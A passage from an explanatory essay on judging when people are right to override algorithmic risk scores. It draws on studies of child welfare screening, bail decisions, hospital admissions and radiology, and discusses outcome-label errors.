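The researchers' interviews and observations show more clearly why workers disagreed with the tool. One caseworker wanted to close a case with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have been no use. This is warranted skepticism about the recommendation even if the score was a perfect forecast. Another wanted to investigate a family with a very low score because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, and there had been a similar report before. Workers complained that the tool did not properly account for the current allegation, which gives them a good reason to depart from the score when the allegation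 is serious, though it is harder to say how far.

Their complaints about poverty have weaker support. Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and some thought being on welfare raised the score. According to county documents, 45 percent of families who received public benefits had lower scores than similar families who didn't. Workers could still be right that poor families score higher overall, because those families may also have more records from public mental health services or the courts. But a screener who lowered the score of every family on welfare would often be lowering a score that being on welfare had already reduced.

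Five caseworkers said that biased reporting made the scores unfair to Black families. If people report Black families more readily for the same behavior, a model that predicts future reports will overestimate danger for those families. That would warrant correcting those families' scores, but not distrusting the tool in general. Nobody in the study measured how large the correction should be.

Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners in the same office make 7 recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. These observations are enough to learn what kinds of reasons workers have, but far too few to know how often their overrides are right.

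In a newer evaluation, Rittenhouse (2026) finds that introducing the Allegheny tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals from the home, and that children in both groups were probably better off. This supports giving workers the tool, but it doesn't establish whether they should have followed it more often.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided some of these problems by randomly deciding which families' scores workers could see, and by using hospital records to measure what happened to the children. *Better Together?* reports their trial, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For families in the treatment group, the team could see a score predicting whether the county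 would remove each child from home within two years. Families stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again.

The teams used the tool, noting the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available. But they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, whether or not they had the tool. A researcher who measured reliance by how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

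Hospital records, however, suggest that showing teams the score reduced harm to children. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, although the evidence for that result alone is weaker (p = 0.068).

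The teams seem to have become better at choosing whom to investigate. When teams had seen the score, the children whose cases they closed suffered less harm afterwards. Investigators, who normally didn't know the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the treatment group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Teams with the tool also wrote more about who was in the family and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, they could pay more attention to the current allegation, which the model doesn't include.

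This is the best evidence here that people can depart from a score often and still make good use of it. The law required some of the departures. The county has to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and shouldn't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

It is less certain whether the teams did better than the tool would have done alone. The law did not allow a group in which the tool made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They favored the tool by assuming that visits had not helped the children outside that 30 percent whom workers investigated. For children in the 30 percent whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from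 a visit. With realistic benefits, children did slightly better when teams used the tool than in this favorable estimate for the tool alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### One override and two outcomes

Suppose a Colorado team sees a score of 20 and closes the case. Children with that score have a 48 percent chance of removal within two years. If removal is the outcome that matters, this chance is well above the 20 percent threshold for investigating in the earlier caseworker example. An auditor with only this information would call the override a mistake, and might call it algorithm aversion if the team often did this.

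An auditor with the hospital records would reach a different conclusion. When teams could see the score, children who scored 20 and whose cases were closed had a harm index only about 0.1 standard deviations above the control group's average, so the teams had mostly closed the cases of children at fairly ordinary risk. When teams couldn't see the score, the children whose cases they closed but who would have scored 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The hospital records therefore support overriding a 20 when the team has seen it, but they also suggest that teams without the tool were missing some children in serious danger.

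The difference between those two groups of children is only suggestive (p = 0.070), and the 48 percent applies to all children who score 20, not just those whose cases the teams close. Hospital visits are also a proxy, since they leave out neglect that never leads to a visit and include some ordinary accidents. But doctors, not the child welfare agency, record them, so they are a useful check on an outcome that the agency controls.

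Even with a perfect measure of danger, we might not be able to tell whether the team was right. Thirty percent of children with the highest score had already been investigated in the year before the report, and another visit might do little for them. A team might reasonably visit a child at lower risk instead, if the visit would help that child more. To judge that choice, we would need to know how much each child would benefit from an investigation, which a forecast of removal doesn't measure.

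Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that this problem is widespread. They review predictive tools in courts, hospitals, schools and social services, and propose judging a tool by how it changes decisions and people's lives, not by its accuracy alone. They also recommend comparing it with what the organization would otherwise do, such as relying on staff discretion or a simple priority list. An override that is worse than a perfect decision may still be better than what the office's old rules would have produced.

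Staff may ignore a tool even when it predicts benefits. Liu and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Behncke and colleagues randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programs according to how much each was likely to help the jobseeker. Those caseworkers largely ignored it. Because the tool was designed to predict benefit rather than risk, a mismatch between the two can't explain why.

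### Comparing judges who see similar cases

According to Liu and colleagues, more than 60 percent of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools in pretrial release decisions. Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, which helps researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

In a made-up example, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing. The first judge releases all of them, and 200 miss court or are re-arrested. The second jails 100 and releases the other 900, of whom 170 miss court or are re-arrested. Since the two groups are similar, about 30 of the 100 she jailed would probably have done so if released. About 20 would be expected if she had picked people at random, so her overrides contain some information about risk. But if 40 of the 100 defendants with the highest risk scores would have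 missed court or been re-arrested, she would have done better to let the algorithm choose whom to jail.

Few judges release everybody, so researchers have to extrapolate from the most lenient ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used the random assignment of cases to judges to evaluate overrides of bail recommendations. It found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random.

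The successful judges were more likely to use relevant private information, while the others were more likely to overreact to striking events. That overreaction looks more like the broken-leg problem, in which people find too many exceptions, than a dislike of algorithms. This assessment of the judges is also based only on recorded misconduct, Y, and leaves out other goals they may have, such as keeping parents with their children.

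*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for prediction mistakes that allows for some differences in judges' goals and private information. Suppose a judge handles many defendants charged with theft. Of the defendants under 25 whom she releases, 40 percent miss court. She also jails some defendants over 40, and it can be estimated from the records of more lenient judges that at most 30 percent of them would have missed court. She must therefore have released some younger defendants whose risk was at least 40 percent and jailed some older ones whose risk was at most 30 percent. No single standard of acceptable risk can justify both decisions, whatever else she knew about the defendants.

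The test assumes that age matters to her only as a predictor of misconduct. If she also thinks jail is worse for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old, her decisions could be consistent. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His test applies whether or not a judge has seen an algorithm's advice, so the mistakes it detects may have nothing to do with aversion to algorithms.

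In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) deal with the missing outcomes by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose she releases 700 of 1,000 defendants in each group, and 140 of them miss court in the group without recommendations, compared with 126 in the group with recommendations. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released, so about 14 more of these people must be among the 300 she jails with recommendations. Since she jails 300 people in each group, she must also jail about 14 fewer who would have come to court. The researchers can estimate this improvement without knowing how many people she jails unnecessarily in either group.

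They applied the method to a trial with one judge and found that recommendations did not make her decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that decisions made by the algorithm alone would have been less accurate. The apparent conflict with Angelova, Dobbie and Yang may arise because this judge is one of the few who do better than an algorithm, or because the two studies involved different courts and tools. Both studies measured accuracy by recorded outcomes.

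### Doctors who know something the model doesn't

A doctor can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have useful information that it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Alur and colleagues, proposes a test for this. Researchers find pairs of patients for whom the algorithm has the same data, but where a doctor admitted one and sent the other home. If the doctor has no information beyond that data, she should be equally likely to have admitted either one.

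Suppose there are 100 pairs in which exactly one patient turned out to need hospital care. A doctor with no extra information would typically have admitted the right one in 50 pairs, give or take 5. If she did so in 65, she probably had information that the algorithm's prediction didn't reflect.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors' decisions to admit patients contained information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score would lose that information. But the result doesn't show that the doctors gave the score the right weight, since a doctor can know something useful that the score misses and still override it too often.

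People can also pass the test without foresight if their decisions affect the recorded outcome. If that outcome is whether a patient received a treatment that only admitted patients can get, the doctor who decides on admission will seem to have known who needed it. In child welfare, a screener could pass the test when the outcome is placement because her investigations lead to placements. A screener with good judgment could also fail, because she might have information about danger that doesn't help predict placement.

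The radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found the underweighting described earlier, avoids the problem of missing outcomes. Radiologists assessed old cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The researchers compared their answers with the judgments of a panel of expert radiologists, who assessed every case. The panel's judgments are closer to Y\* than billing codes would be, although the experts could make the same mistakes as the participants.

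Giving radiologists the patient's history improved their assessments, but giving them the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. This may be because they gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its evidence overlapped with their own. Suppose a disease has a 50 percent base rate, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance at 70 percent after seeing the same X-ray. The combined chance would be about 84 percent if their evidence were independent, but it is still 70 percent if both are relying on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the evidence as independent can become too confident when the AI agrees with her, and still give it too little weight when it disagrees.

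The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work together. Because the researchers knew what both the AI and the radiologists had seen, they have better grounds for calling the underweighting a mistake than researchers who have only hospital records.

Other hospital tools deserve little weight even for predicting the recorded outcome. Wong and colleagues (2021), whom Liu and colleagues cite, evaluated a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gave alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients but caught only 33 percent of those with sepsis, so a patient with an alert was only about 1.8 times as likely as average to have it. If 5 percent of patients had sepsis, about 9 percent of those with alerts would have it. A doctor who had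 examined the patient and found no sign of infection would often be right to dismiss the alert.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a vendor's accuracy figures may come from patients unlike the hospital's. A doctor who doubts such a figure isn't necessarily averse to algorithms, and the hospital could check past alerts to see if she is right.

### Allowing for errors in the outcome

Most of these methods deal with missing outcomes better than they deal with outcomes that measure the wrong thing.

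| Method | What it needs | What the verdict concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing displayed and corrected scores | A fault that displayed some wrong scores | Y, as forecast by the model |
| Randomly giving teams the tool and checking hospital records | A trial and records from outside the agency | A second proxy for Y\* |
| Comparing judges | Random assignment of cases | Y |
| Rambachan's test | Limits on what the missing outcomes could be, and a trait that judges don't value for its own sake | Y |
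| Ben-Michael and colleagues' framework | Randomly withheld recommendations | Y |
| Alur and colleagues' test | Pairs of cases that look the same to the algorithm | Y |
| Comparison with an expert panel | Experts who judge every case | Expert opinion, which may be close to Y\* |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range of errors in Y | Y\*, if the range is right |

These methods can use another outcome if one is available. If specialists had assessed the danger to every child independently of the screener's decision, an auditor could use those assessments in Alur and colleagues' test to get a result about danger. Without a better outcome, an auditor can use the sensitivity analysis that Guerdan and colleagues recommend to find out how bad the label would have to be to reverse a result.

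Suppose a county reviews the cases that screeners closed against the tool's advice and finds that 30 percent of the children later had a recorded problem. Against the same 20 percent threshold, the overrides look unwarranted as a group. But some of the recorded problems may be false. If the records miss no children in danger, the rate corrected with the formula for yes-or-no labels falls below 20 percent when more than 12.5 percent of safe children have a recorded problem. If the records also miss 20 percent of children in danger, the corrected rate falls below 20 percent only when more than 17.5 percent of safe children have one.

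Error rates that high are more plausible for some labels than for others. If the label is another call to the hotline, one safe child in eight could easily be mislabeled, because a neighbor or teacher might call again about the same harmless thing. The county then has little basis for criticizing the overrides. If the label is a doctor's finding that somebody injured the child, a false-positive rate of 12.5 percent is hard to believe, and the screeners probably closed too many cases.

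The county also needs the error rates for the families whose cases screeners closed, which may differ from the county's average rates. If screeners mostly override high scores for families whom the agency watches closely, false reports are probably more common among those families than across the county. An auditor who used the county's average would then judge the screeners too harshly. To estimate these rates better, the county could ask specialists to assess a random sample of the closed cases without telling them the score or the screener's decision.
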